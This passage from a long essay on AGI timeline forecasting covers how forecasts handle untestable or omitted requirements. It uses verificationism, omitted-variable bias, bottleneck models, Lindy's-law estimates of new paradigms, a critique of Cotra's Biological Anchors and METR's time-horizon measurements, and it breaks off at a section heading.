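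Leaving out these achievements is much more likely to matter than leaving out experience, because they would have observable consequences. But nobody can count insights that nobody has had yet. Kurzweil responded with quantities he could estimate. He put the doubling time of software productivity at about six years, and that of processor price-performance at about one year. At those rates, productivity would rise about 28-fold between 2001 and 2030, while processors would improve about 500,000-fold by 2020. He expected programmers to copy the brain's methods rather than design intelligence from nothing. As an example, he cited Lloyd Watts, who had modelled more than a dozen brain regions involved in hearing and used the results to pick out one speaker against background noise.

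Kurzweil also saw "engineer's pessimism" in Lanier, the tendency of people who struggle with today's difficulties to underrate steady exponential progress. He recalled the biochemists of 1985, who had spent a year transcribing a ten-thousandth of the human genome and could not believe that the rest would take only fifteen years. The example is a fair warning to sceptics, but one can predict a date from a growth rate only by knowing how much work remains. The biochemists could estimate that from the rough length of the genome, whereas nobody knew how many more insights it would take to get from the software of 2001 to human-level intelligence.

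Lanier's *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000) illustrates the problem with dinosaurs, which competed in size and grew ever larger. A dinosaur who extrapolated the trend might have concluded that its descendants would one day touch the moon. Kurzweil replied that greater size may or may not help an animal, whereas cheaper computing is always an advantage. His reply explains why people will keep making computers cheaper, but it doesn't show whether cheaper computers will be enough for artificial general intelligence. The trend in computing costs could look just as smooth until some other requirement began to matter.

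### Verification, falsification and the invisible photon

Premise 2 owes some of its appeal to verificationism, which a group of philosophers and scientists in Vienna developed in the 1920s and 1930s. In the version A. J. Ayer made famous in English in 1936, a statement has meaning only if it is true or false by definition or some possible observation would bear on it. A claim about an aspect with no observable consequences would then be meaningless, and nobody would need to refute it. Critics objected, among other things, that no observation seems to bear on verificationism itself.

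Even a verificationist has no reason to accept premise 2 for aspects of intelligence that are untestable at present. Ayer required only that a statement be verifiable in principle. His example was mountains on the far side of the moon, which nobody could see in 1936. The claim that they existed was meaningful because people knew what observations would settle it. A Soviet probe photographed the far side in 1959.

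Karl Popper's test of falsifiability is also easy to misuse here. In 1934 he proposed that a theory is scientific only if it rules out some observation that could occur. He meant this to separate science from other kinds of statement, not to identify which statements are true or even meaningful. An unfalsifiable speculation may still be true, and Popper thought that some, such as ancient Greek atomism, had helped science progress.

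No event could refute the claim that AGI requires an ingredient nobody can detect, because if AGI arrived, someone who believes the claim could say that the system must have acquired the ingredient. Popper's criterion is a good reason to keep such a claim out of a scientific forecast, but not to think it false. Someone who believes the claim could also make a falsifiable prediction instead, such as "No AI system trained by present methods will run a research programme unaided for a year before 2040", and they may have arrived at it by thinking about an ingredient that nobody can yet measure.

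Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in the Implied Invisible*, disputes the more basic idea that whatever people cannot detect does not exist. He imagines sending a photon, a particle of light, into the emptiness between clusters of galaxies. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, nothing that happens to the photon after a certain time can ever affect anyone here. The well-tested laws of physics imply that the photon still exists after that time, and it would be silly to conclude that it vanishes, since its disappearance would require an extra law.

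He distinguishes this belief in the "implied invisible" from belief in the "additional invisible", such as the idea that the photon hit an unseen speck of dust. Belief in the implied invisible needs no separate evidence, because whoever believes the laws is already committed to their consequences, but belief in the additional invisible does.

The photon is real but untestable in principle, and it can no longer affect any outcome here. So it does not refute premise 2, though it does refute the stronger claim that things untestable in principle are unreal. Yudkowsky's distinction is more useful for aspects that are untestable at present. Suppose a theory of learning had passed many tests and implied that no system could run a long research project unless it kept learning throughout. A forecaster who accepted the theory would have to take the requirement seriously, even if nobody could yet check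 it on a project of that length. If the critic had proposed the requirement without any tested theory behind it, the forecaster would have much less reason to consider it.

The opinion researcher Daniel Yankelovich described the practical version of the mistake, now called the McNamara fallacy after Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary during much of the Vietnam War. (Kelleher (2021), in *‘McNamara's’ and Other Fallacies in Dentistry*, credits the writer Charles Handy with popularising the phrase.) First, people measure what is easy to measure, which is fine as far as it goes. Second, they disregard what is hard to measure, or give it an arbitrary number. Third, they presume that it isn't important, and fourth, they say that it doesn't exist. A forecaster who extends a trend in test scores has taken the first, harmless step. Someone who argues from premises 1 and 2 that an omitted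 aspect cannot matter has reached the third.

Yankelovich objected to the arbitrary number as well as to the neglect. His objection to arbitrary numbers applies to critics who say that a missing ingredient will delay AGI by thirty years.

### Why invented causes deserve little weight

A forecaster can give up premise 2 and still have a good reason to leave most untestable aspects out. Nobody can tell how far such an aspect would move the date of AGI, or often even in which direction, so anyone can invent one to support any date. One person might say that AGI needs a spark of insight that will take fifty years to reproduce. Another might say that human brains have a hidden handicap that machines will escape, so AGI will come ten years early. If neither has any evidence, a forecaster who takes one claim into account should do the same with the other, and the forecast will then depend on what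 people happen to imagine. A requirement such as the spark of insight, if real, can delay AGI but not hasten it, but the length of the delay is still a guess.

Carl Sagan's parable of the dragon, which *Belief in Belief* retells, shows how such claims can go wrong. A man says there is a dragon in his garage. When visitors ask to see it, he says it is invisible. An invisible dragon could still be tested for, since it might breathe audibly or leave footprints. But when the visitors propose to listen for its breathing, he quickly adds that it is inaudible too. He seems to know in advance which results he will have to explain away. Kurzweil had a similar complaint about sceptics of AI. He wrote that until machines match people in every respect, it will always be possible to call the glass half empty, and that once a machine achieves something, people stop regarding it as AI. A critic who renames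 the missing ingredient each time an AI system passes a test behaves like the dragon's owner.

Yudkowsky's essay puts the complaint in mathematical form. A hypothesis that takes 100 bits to write down is one of 2^100 possible hypotheses of that length. They share the available probability, so each starts with a tiny amount, and it takes about 100 bits of evidence to make up for that. Suppose a critic says that AGI depends on a particular process in a particular kind of brain cell, and that engineers will need a particular number of years to copy that process. If each of these three details is one of eight equally plausible options, the story starts with a probability of 1 in 512 (8 × 8 × 8), even if something of the general kind is certainly true. Adding details makes the story less probable, even though it also makes it more vivid. The vaguer claim that something is missing avoids most of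 this penalty, but it is much less useful for predicting when AGI will arrive.

The medical debate of 1900 supports both the objection to premise 2 and this reply. Doctors then suspected two unseen causes of scurvy, a substance missing from food and a poison in tainted meat. The missing substance was the real cause, and a doctor who ignored whatever was hard to measure would have dismissed it. But a resolve to take unseen causes seriously would, by itself, have given doctors just as much reason to fear the poison. Other evidence favoured the missing substance, above all the recovery of sailors who ate oranges and lemons.

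The burden-of-proof reply succeeds against aspects whose only support is that nobody can rule them out. It is weaker against an aspect with indirect support, such as one that a well-tested theory implies or one whose absence has made a difference elsewhere. The reply also applies to optimists, because "More computing power is all that AGI needs" is a general claim about what intelligence requires and needs evidence as much as the claim that something is missing.

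### What a missing test is worth as evidence

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI requires something today's AI systems lack. Someone then devises a test that would detect this gap 90% of the time if it existed and would never report it falsely. The systems pass. Before the test, there were 20 chances in 100 that the gap existed, and the test would have found it in 18 of those. That leaves 2 chances that the gap exists and 80 that it doesn't, so the probability falls to 2 in 82, or about 2.4%.

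Without a test, the probability stays at 20%, because nobody would have found the lack even if it were real. A forecaster who ignores the aspect because it can't be tested is treating that probability as zero, while a critic would need it to rise to 90% to be confident of a long delay. The forecaster who names 2028 or the critic who insists on 2070 could be right, but untestability is not a reason to believe either of them.

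The forecaster can still look for indirect evidence. Nobody in 1875 could have measured vitamin C, but a careful surgeon could have asked whether the juice in the ship's stores came from the same fruit as the juice that had protected the *Investigator*'s crew. Similarly, a forecaster who relies on test scores can look at the conditions under which high scores went with good work in people or earlier AI systems, and ask how far those conditions still hold for the systems in the forecast.

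## The statistics of leaving something out

A line can fit every past result while leaving out one of the causes. Its predictions go wrong only when that cause stops changing as it did before. Statisticians call the underlying problem omitted-variable bias, and its formula also shows why many omissions do no harm.

### A cause that moves with the proxy

Suppose that the ability of AI systems, Y, depends on computing power, C, and on something the forecaster does not measure, X. X might be the quality of the training data or the stock of good ideas about algorithms. Suppose also that

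Y = aC + bX

so that each unit of computing power adds a to ability and each unit of X adds b. A forecaster who has records of only Y and C draws the best straight line through them and reads its slope as the effect of computing power. But if X rose by d units, on average, whenever C rose by one, then each extra unit of computing power came with d extra units of X, which added bd to ability. The slope of the line is therefore a + bd, and the extra bd is the bias.

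Let a = 1, b = 0.5 and d = 1, and let computing power rise by 1 a year. The slope is 1.5, so the forecaster expects ability to rise by 1.5 a year. If AGI requires a gain of 9, the forecaster expects it in six years. But suppose X stops rising today. Ability then rises by only 1 a year, from computing power alone, and the gain of 9 takes nine years. The forecast is three years too early, even if the line fit every past observation exactly.

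"Bias" is a slightly misleading word here, because leaving out X is harmless for some purposes. Someone deciding whether to buy more computers needs to know a, since buying computers does not by itself produce more X. But a forecaster who only wants the date needs a + bd, and doesn't have to identify X as long as it keeps rising with C at the same rate, d. A change in d can also make the forecast date too late. If X starts to rise by 2 a year, perhaps because AI systems have begun to help with research, the gain of 9 takes four and a half years.

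For the navy's juice ration, a is 0 in the formula because the juice prevented scurvy only through its vitamin C. When the Admiralty switched from lemons to limes, the vitamin C in each ounce (d) fell sharply, and the size of the ration stopped predicting the crews' health.

The expected delay depends on how much of the past progress came from X. In the example, X accounted for a third of it (0.5 out of 1.5), and losing X multiplied the wait by 1.5. If X had accounted for half, the wait would have doubled, and if it had accounted for nine-tenths, the wait would have been ten times as long. For large language models, the blogger titotal says it is still debated how much each cause contributed to the progress since GPT-2, a model from 2019. The causes titotal lists include more computing power, more training data, a larger workforce and new techniques such as chain of thought, in which an AI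 system works through intermediate steps before it answers.

The debate is hard to settle because the causes all grew at once. If C and X have always risen in step, three pairs of values fit the records equally well: a = 1 and b = 0.5, a = 0.5 and b = 1, and a = 1.5 and b = 0. Yet if X stops rising, the gain of 9 takes nine years with the first pair, eighteen with the second and six with the third. Measuring X would not help, because the records contain no period in which one cause grew without the other. The forecaster would have to find such a period or create one, for instance by training a series of AI systems on the same data with increasing computing power.

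### A bottleneck

So far, enough computing power can always make up for a shortage of X. This isn't true of a bottleneck, a requirement whose absence caps performance however much the other inputs grow. The simplest formula for one is

Y = min(C, X)

which makes ability equal to whichever of the two is smaller. Suppose that X is stuck at 5, while C starts at zero and rises by 1 a year. For five years ability equals C and climbs in a straight line. A forecaster in the fourth year would reasonably expect it to reach 9 in the ninth. In fact it stops at 5 and never reaches 9, even if C goes on to 100.

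In the earlier example, X made the line steeper, so a careful forecaster might have wondered why computing power seemed to achieve so much. But a bottleneck doesn't affect the line until it starts to limit progress. In the fourth year the slope is exactly 1, and no statistical method could detect X in the data. Smooth past progress is therefore poor evidence against a bottleneck.

Many real requirements probably lie between these two extremes, in that strength elsewhere can make up for a weakness, but at a growing cost. Suppose that ability is some kind of average of C and X, and that X is stuck at 5. The computing power needed to bring ability up to 9 then depends on the kind of average:

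| How C and X combine | C needed for an ability of 9 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary average, (C + X)/2 | 13 |
| Geometric mean, √(CX) | 16.2 |
| Harmonic mean, 2/(1/C + 1/X) | 45 |
| Minimum | No amount is enough |

If X had kept pace with C, a C of 9 would have been enough in every row. (The adjustable score in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* moves down a similar scale as its setting p falls.) So two forecasters can agree that AI systems lack something, and how badly, but give dates decades apart because they disagree about how far other strengths make up for it.

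A bottleneck can also end abruptly. Suppose that X stays at 5 until the twelfth year, when a discovery raises it to 20. Computing power has kept growing and is now at 12, so ability jumps from 5 to 12. It therefore passes 9 three years later than the original trend implied, after seven years without visible progress. Someone who extrapolated the flat line in the eleventh year would have made a worse forecast than someone who had stuck to the original trend.

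In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten collects cases of both kinds of error. He describes how the airspeed record rose through several generations of engine, each of which improved until it reached its limit and a better one replaced it. The last generation reached about 3,500 km/h. Nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor, and the record still stands. He also lists forecasters who expected a limit too soon. United Nations demographers repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would level off, and energy forecasters predicted every year that solar power's growth was about to slow. In early 2026 a team from the Wharton business school fitted curves to a measure of AI progress and predicted a slowdown, but the next AI system released contradicted their forecast. Alexander chose these cases to make a point, so they don't show how often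 such forecasts fail. They do illustrate that a forecaster can be right that a limit exists and still have little idea when progress will reach it.

### A requirement nobody can describe

These formulas work only if someone can name X. A critic may suspect that AGI requires something more but be unable to say what. The forecaster can allow for this suspicion by weighing two possibilities.

Suppose a forecaster thinks that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by a certain date if it has no hidden requirement, and a 10% chance if it has one. Suppose the forecaster also thinks there is a 30% chance of a hidden requirement. The overall probability is

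0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10% = 35% + 3% = 38%.

Someone who ignored the possibility of a requirement would forecast 50%, and someone who was sure there was one would forecast 10%. Each ten-point increase in the probability of a requirement lowers the forecast by four points. The forecaster doesn't have to know what the requirement is, only how likely it is and how much it would slow progress.

The same method gives a new even-odds date. Suppose the two probabilities rise to 70% and 30% five years later. The total is then 58% (0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 30%). If it rises steadily from 38% to 58%, it passes 50% three years after the original date, so the forecaster should push the even-odds date back by about three years, even if the delay would be much longer should the requirement exist.

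If the original date passes without AGI, a hidden requirement becomes more likely. The chance of no AGI by then was 62%, of which 27 points came from the cases with a hidden requirement (90% of 30%). The probability of a hidden requirement therefore rises from 30% to 27/62, or about 44%. One missed date is some evidence that the forecast left out something important, but it is far from proof.

Forecasters can easily make this correction twice. If the 50% came from the track record of earlier forecasts, it already reflects the hidden requirements that upset them, and a second deduction would count the same risk again. The forecaster should also allow for unexpected help. With a 10% chance of an unforeseen shortcut that would raise the probability to 80%, and the same 30% chance of a hidden requirement, the total comes to 41%. (Some forecasting models handle omissions differently, by adding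 extra time for the difference between passing tests and doing real work.)

All of this depends on judgements. The 10% is especially hard to justify because it is an estimate of how quickly researchers could discover what is missing and use the discovery to build AGI.

### Waiting for the next paradigm

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Alexander argues that the estimate should be higher than many sceptics assume. He is responding to the argument that large language models can never become AGI, that AGI will take a new paradigm, and that it is therefore too far away to worry about. A new paradigm here means a method of building AI that differs from today's as much as large language models differed from what came before them. Alexander accepts for the sake of argument that AGI needs a new paradigm, and disputes only that this makes it too far away to worry about.

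Alexander begins by asking how new the paradigm would have to be. His landmarks include neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron (an early layered network) in 1967, modern deep learning (training networks with many layers) in 2010, the transformer (the network design behind large language models) in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and chain of thought in 2024. He compares the list to an evolutionary tree and asks where AGI would branch off. He thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning. Artificial networks resemble brains only loosely, which weakens the first inference. But prominent sceptics such as Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus also tend to think the field went wrong with large language models, not with neural networks. On this view, AGI needs an advance about as big as the transformer or, at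 worst, deep learning.

Alexander uses Lindy's law to estimate how long such an advance will take. In the version that *Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect* quotes, the future life expectancy of a technology or an idea is proportional to its present age. The transformer is nine years old, so Alexander expects to wait another nine years for something as revolutionary. He expects to wait sixteen years for something as revolutionary as deep learning. He gives the first advance a 25% chance of arriving within three years and the second a 25% chance of arriving within five.

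His figures follow from a simple rule. Suppose that the last comparable advance came a years ago, and that today is a random moment in the gap between that advance and the next. Then the fraction of the gap that has already passed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The wait from now will be longer than t years only if the whole gap is longer than a + t, which means that the fraction already past is less than a/(a + t). So

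P(wait longer than t) = a/(a + t).

This also assumes that the forecaster began with no idea of the scale of the gap, so that a gap of 1 to 10 years seemed as likely as one of 10 to 100. Alexander illustrates the rule with a geyser that has a sign giving the time of its last eruption. A visitor should not expect to see an eruption within the hour if the last was 100,000 years ago, but if it was ten minutes ago, the rule gives an 86% chance of one (1 − 10/70).

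The median is the value of t at which a/(a + t) equals one half, so t = a, which is 9 years for the transformer and 16 for deep learning. At the 25th percentile it equals three quarters, so t = a/3, which is 3 years for the transformer and 5.3 for deep learning. Alexander doesn't print the formula in either essay, but *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives a 22% chance that a seven-year-old trend will end within two more years, which is what the rule implies (2/9).

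He concludes that even people who think AGI needs an advance of this size should see a 25% chance of one within three to five years. This is a good reply to the claim that AGI is too remote to worry about, since few people ignore a serious danger with a one-in-four chance of arriving that soon. It is much less useful for choosing a date. The same rule gives a 25% chance that the next advance on the scale of the transformer is more than 27 years away (9/36), and a 10% chance that it is more than 81 years away. The possible waits are so spread out that they have no finite average, so "nine more years" can only be a median.

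Alexander adds that three to five years roughly matches the forecasts of people who expect large language models to reach AGI unaided. But he is comparing the early end of one range with what those people consider likely. By his own rule, the new advance has an even chance of arriving by 2035, and researchers would still have to turn it into AGI.

The number of missing advances matters even more. If AGI requires two independent advances, each with a 25% chance of arriving within three years, the chance of getting both in time is about 6% (0.25 × 0.25). The median wait for both is about 22 years, compared with nine for one. The advances may well not be independent, however. The same laboratories would be looking for both, and whatever sped up one search would probably speed up the other, which could raise the chance of both to as much as 25%. But if nobody can start on the second advance until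 the first is finished, the chance is below 6%. A sceptic who gives reasons to think that AI systems lack both continual learning and some separate ability has a much stronger case for a late date than one who says only that AGI needs a breakthrough.

### Which advances count

The rule's only input is the time since the last comparable advance, so its prediction depends on which advances count as comparable. *Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect* raises this difficulty about Lindy predictions in general. It discusses how to define the thing whose age matters and how often to update the prediction, though it treats these as problems of making a loose claim unambiguous.

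For AI, the estimated wait depends heavily on which advances count as comparable. The median is two years if chain of thought counts, but 59 if only something as fundamental as the multi-layer perceptron does. The gaps between the landmarks on Alexander's list from 1967 onwards were 43, 7, 5 and 2 years. They average about 14 years, but they have been shrinking, so a forecaster who extended that trend would expect the next landmark almost immediately. The list is also open to dispute. It leaves out backpropagation, the method of training layered networks that became widely known in the 1980s, and including it would break up the 43-year gap.

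The rule would also have predicted poorly in some past years. In 2009, 42 years after the multi-layer perceptron, it would have put the median date of the next advance at 2051 and given about a 2% chance of one in 2010, when Alexander says modern deep learning arrived. In 2018, a year after the transformer, it would have predicted an equally important advance by about 2019. A defender can reply that the rule is meant for people who know nothing else, and that its predictions should be too early about as often as too late.

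That reply works only if people apply the rule at random moments. But they tend to ask about the next AI breakthrough when AI is in the news, which is often soon after the last one. The elapsed time will usually be short compared with the whole gap, so the predicted waits will be too short.

Forecasters also know more about AI research than a passer-by knows about a geyser. Alexander accepts that understanding a process is better than applying Lindy's law to it. He acknowledges that discoveries may get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, but replies that fields also gain researchers, which usually keeps the time between advances roughly constant. Because the number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented pace and AI systems will soon add to their efforts, he expects progress to be faster than the rule implies and calls the rule "a useful upper bound".

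More researchers should help, although many of them are improving large language models rather than looking for a replacement. But Alexander is adjusting the estimate for what he knows about the field, and sceptics can do the same. If they know of a problem that capable people have failed to solve for decades, they have a reason to expect a longer wait than Lindy's law gives. The law is a sensible starting point for someone who knows of no such reasons, but it can't show that the reasons are bad.

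### From a new idea to AGI

After discovering a new paradigm, researchers would still have to turn it into AGI. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT's release in 2022. Alexander replies that researchers spent most of that time scaling up, and that a laboratory with a promising idea could now give it enormous computing power straight away. This is plausible, but existing chips and software are suited to today's methods and might work badly with another. Researchers also spent those five years on experiments, many of which had to wait for the results of earlier ones. Under Alexander's rule, the chance that an advance like the transformer is made and turned into AGI within ten years is 50% if the conversion takes one year and 36% if it takes five.

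People disagree about the conversion far more widely than this. In an online forum in 2025, a sceptic put the chance of AGI within seven years below 0.1%. The sceptic required AGI to learn from as few examples as a person does and to be as reliable, adaptable and inventive as a person. The sceptic thought that large language models would not get there, and that even if somebody discovered a better paradigm soon, it was extremely unlikely to go from conception to AGI in seven years.

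An opponent, who also doubted that large language models would become AGI, pointed to a method that in 2018 amounted to a paper or two. The opponent argued that people then would have called it extremely unlikely that within seven years the method would attract hundreds of billions of dollars, pass doctoral-level examinations and solve new International Mathematical Olympiad problems, yet it did. The opponent thought something like even odds on seven years was a more reasonable starting point.

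The sceptic answered that large language models had not become AGI in those seven years. So the example shows that a method can improve very quickly, but not that it can improve enough to become AGI. It is also only one example, and deep learning's breakthrough came about four decades after backpropagation, which the sceptic dated to 1970.

The sceptic also made a more general objection, that predicting the content of a scientific discovery is in effect making it, so guessing at the probability of future discoveries is close to pointless. The opponent replied that if nobody can know how long a discovery will take, nobody can be confident that it will take more than seven years. I think this is right, at least as a reply to a figure below 0.1%. But ignorance supports even odds no better than other moderate figures, and the opponent would not have objected to a figure of "under 20%".

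Part of the disagreement was about when to start counting. The opponent agreed that getting from a first obscure paper to superhuman AI takes much longer than seven years, but was talking about the last stretch, after a method has begun to impress people. Many little-known research programmes have been under way for years or decades, and one of them may already be most of the way there. This is a fair point against anyone who counts from the day a new method becomes famous, but it doesn't show how far any particular programme has got.

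*Foom & Doom 1*, an essay on how suddenly such a method might succeed, estimates that a future paradigm might need only 0 to 30 person-years of research to get from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence. (Thirty person-years is the work of thirty people for a year.) It says the scenario *AI 2027* envisages millions of person-years for the same progress. The essay attributes the difference to the kind of AI involved. For AI that works more like a brain than large language models do, most of the work would go into making it relevant at all. A reader of the essay objected that developers could probably combine the new method with the imitation of human text that large language models rely on, which would make progress more gradual.

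If the essay is right, test scores would give almost no warning, because the new systems would score badly until shortly before they surpassed people. But its estimate is a conjecture about a method that nobody has yet demonstrated, and its author calls the belief unusual. The estimate also covers only the final stretch of research, so even if that stretch takes a single year, the forecaster still needs to know when it will begin.

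These disagreements affect a forecast more when the forecaster thinks AGI is more likely to need a new paradigm. The earlier calculation assumed a 30% chance of a hidden requirement, and a 10% chance that AGI would arrive in time if the requirement existed. Replacing that 10% with the sceptic's 0.1% lowers the total from 38% to about 35%, and replacing it with 20% raises the total to 41%, a range of about six percentage points. For a forecaster who is certain that AGI needs a new paradigm, the same estimates would give forecasts ranging from 0.1% to 20%.

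Another of Alexander's arguments would make the waiting times almost irrelevant. He says that new paradigms have helped in the past by letting scaling continue after an old method stopped turning extra computing power into better results. Large language models still improve with more computing power, so the leading companies have no reason to risk a change. If scaling stopped working, he expects a few months of confusion while the companies tried existing proposals, and then progress at the old rate. He therefore thinks that extrapolating from large language models is the best forecast even if they never become AGI themselves.

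In the first formula, Alexander is claiming that d will stay the same because companies will supply more X whenever a shortage begins to slow progress. The record since 2010 gives this some support, since it already includes several changes of method and a trend line through it reflects their effect. But his own list has a 43-year gap before 2010. He could say that computers were too slow in those decades for better ideas to help much, in which case the gap is no guide to the present. The airspeed record is a harder case for him, because engineers switched to a new kind of engine several times and then stopped when nobody would pay for the next. AI companies have a much stronger motive to keep paying. Still, a delay can be as short as a few months only if somebody has already had the right idea. If nobody has, the companies can pay for a search without knowing how long it will take.

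## How forecasting models treat what they do not represent

To account for aspects of intelligence they cannot measure, some AGI forecasters add a gap term, which is extra time for the difference between passing tests and doing the real work. Others lower their confidence in any particular year. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors*, the most influential forecast of the early 2020s, mostly ignored what it could not measure.

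### Biological Anchors

Cotra tried to work out how much computing power it would take to train an AI system capable enough to transform the world, and when developers would be able to afford it. She had no such system to examine, so she used the human brain as a guide. Her calculation had four steps:

1. Estimate how much computation a human brain does each second.
2. Use this to estimate how much computation it would take to train a comparable AI system with the methods of 2020.
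3. Project how fast the available computing power will grow, and how fast better algorithms will reduce the amount needed.
4. Find the year in which the supply catches up with the need.

A crude version of step 2 assumes that training an AGI takes as much computation as a human brain does while growing up. If a brain does 10^15 operations a second, a common middle estimate, it does 10^24 in a billion seconds, or about 32 years. GPT-3, the most advanced AI system of 2020, had taken about 10^23 operations to train, so on this version AGI would take only about ten times as much. Cotra gave this version little weight, because neural networks need far more examples than children do. She gave more weight to calculations that started with a brain-sized network and estimated how much training it would need. The estimate depended on the length of the tasks, since a system that gets feedback only after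 a week has to do a week's computation for each training example. Another calculation counted all the computation done by animal brains over the history of evolution. Cotra took a weighted average of these "anchors" and arrived at a median date in the 2050s.

Cotra's forecast assumed that known methods, steadily improved and given enough computing power, would be sufficient. It did not represent continual learning or judgement about which problems to pursue. Cotra considered breakthroughs that might make an impossible training task feasible, and she reserved about a tenth of her probability for the possibility that all her anchors, or estimates of the computing power required, were too low. But the forecast date depended mainly on the growth of computing power.

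### Why the 2050s now look too late

In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander reviews the forecast and says he thinks Cotra was right that more computing power would drive progress, but that her date is about twenty years too late. His preferred explanation is that she underestimated the growth of effective computing power, which is the amount available adjusted for how efficiently algorithms use it. Her figures, like those in Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to her model, implied that it would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it actually grew 10.7-fold a year.

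The effect on the date follows from a short formula. If effective computing power has to grow by a factor of 10^n, and it grows by a factor of g each year, the wait is

n / log₁₀ g years.

Alexander puts the distance from GPT-3 to AGI at roughly twelve powers of ten. Covering that distance takes 21.6 years at 3.6-fold growth a year (12/0.556) and 11.7 years at 10.7-fold growth. Cotra's own date was later than the 21.6-year figure would suggest, partly because she expected spending growth to slow.

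Most of the error came from the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but the actual rate was about 3 times. Correcting that number alone shortens the predicted wait from 21.6 years to 13. The rest of the error came from the growth of raw computing power, partly because neither Cotra nor Davidson allowed for companies spending longer on each training run. That was a real omission, but the length of a training run is an easily measured quantity rather than an aspect of intelligence.

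The direction of the error is also evidence that a missing requirement did not cause it. A forecaster who overlooks something AGI needs will predict a date that is too early, and Cotra's date seems to have been too late.

The wrong number did come from a weak proxy, however. Cotra relied mainly on a study of programs that classify images. It found that matching the 2012 performance of a program called AlexNet took 44 times less computation by 2019. The requirement halved about every 16 months, which means algorithms became about 1.7 times as efficient each year. Later research showed that the rate can differ by a factor of ten between tasks. There is much more room for improvement at the frontier than in matching an old result on an easy task.

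Cotra then lowered the rate from 1.7 to about 1.3. She reasoned that researchers could work directly on image classification but not on a transformative system that nobody had built. Such a system might also need progress on several partly separate problems, such as vision, language and movement. This allowance for difficulties that the proxy left out made her forecast worse. It lengthened the wait in the simplified calculation from 18 years to 21.6.

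One reader of Astral Codex Ten suspected that social pressure had largely decided Cotra's date in advance. If she had used a higher rate of algorithmic progress, the reader suggested, she would have adjusted some other number until the date sounded reasonable again. Alexander replied that she had little freedom, because the study she used was the only suitable one at the time. The reader answered that when Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022, she listed about five changes, none of which was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. This shows that she had more freedom than Alexander allowed, but not that she used it to reach a date that sounded reasonable.

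By using ranges instead of single values, a forecaster can protect against a wrong number without knowing which number is wrong. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, criticised Cotra for using single values for algorithmic progress and the fall in computing prices. As a result, she gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast. With a wide range for algorithmic progress, the same calculation would have given early dates a much higher probability and shown how much the forecast depended on a number she said she had spent the least time on.

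### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky objected to the whole method in 2021. He argued that brains and computers use computation so differently that knowing how much a brain uses is little help in predicting how much AGI will need. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so a brain must do an enormous number of operations at once. A computer chip can do billions of steps a second, one after another, and far more precisely. A brain also runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. He argued that the amount of computation AGI needs depends on how much its builders know about making minds, and that a discovery could change it completely.

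This objection concerns an omitted aspect, since the forecast represented how much computation brains do but not how they do it. Yudkowsky expected AGI before the 2050s rather than later, because he thought that if existing methods were going to take that long, researchers would probably find better ones first.

Alexander finds that no such change of method had occurred by early 2026. Systems that spend more computation on each answer have improved quickly since 2024, but he does not consider this a big enough break. Yudkowsky's preference for an earlier date therefore looks right, although progress came from the methods he doubted. Alexander also reports that the choice of anchors made little difference. The date hardly moves if he keeps only the most plausible one, a human brain working on tasks that take hours to days.

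That answers the complaint that some of the anchors were strange, but not Yudkowsky's main objection. All the anchors come from biology, so if biology is a poor guide, they could all be wrong. Nobody will know how much computation AGI takes until somebody builds it. The growth rates Alexander corrects are measurements, but he bases his claim that a forecast of the 2050s is twenty years too late on a comparison with more recent forecasts, including one he helped write.

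### METR's time horizon

Those recent forecasts rely less on comparisons with the brain and more on time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and records or estimates how long each takes a skilled person. AI systems attempt the tasks, and METR fits a curve relating each system's success rate to task length. A system's time horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses a chosen success rate, usually 50%.

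The curve has a simple form. If t is the time a task takes a person and h is the 50% time horizon, then

odds of success = (h/t)^k

where k describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. At t = h the odds are even. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic system it evaluated in early 2026, at 16 hours or more. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), gives its 80% horizon as 4 hours. An 80% chance is odds of 4 to 1, so if the 50% horizon was exactly 16 hours, k is 1. The same curve would then put the 99% horizon at about ten minutes (16 hours divided by 99). An employer who needs work to be right nearly every time might care more about the ten minutes than about the 16 hours.

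An omitted aspect affects the time horizon only if lacking it makes AI systems fail METR's tasks. For example, a system that cannot remember last month's work can still complete a task that takes an afternoon. Real work is also often messier than tasks that are scored automatically. The horizon depends heavily on which tasks are chosen. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, AI systems will have a 50% horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, but a 90% horizon more like hours or days on the same tasks.

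METR is also running out of tasks hard enough to reliably measure the most capable systems, which are the ones forecasters most need to know about. Its collection had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In June 2026 it published figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI system, and called none of them robust.

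A forecaster needs a doubling time and a target to turn the time horizon into a date. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 and about 196 days since 2019. Going from a horizon of 16 hours to one of 2,000 hours, a working year, takes about seven doublings, or 1.7 years at the faster rate and 3.7 at the slower. METR's measurements do not determine the target. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo lowered the horizon he thought necessary for fully automated programming from three years to one. At the update's doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months, that alone would bring his date forward by six or seven months. The lower target reflects his judgement of what a one-year task requires, including abilities that nobody has measured separately.

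### Time for the gaps

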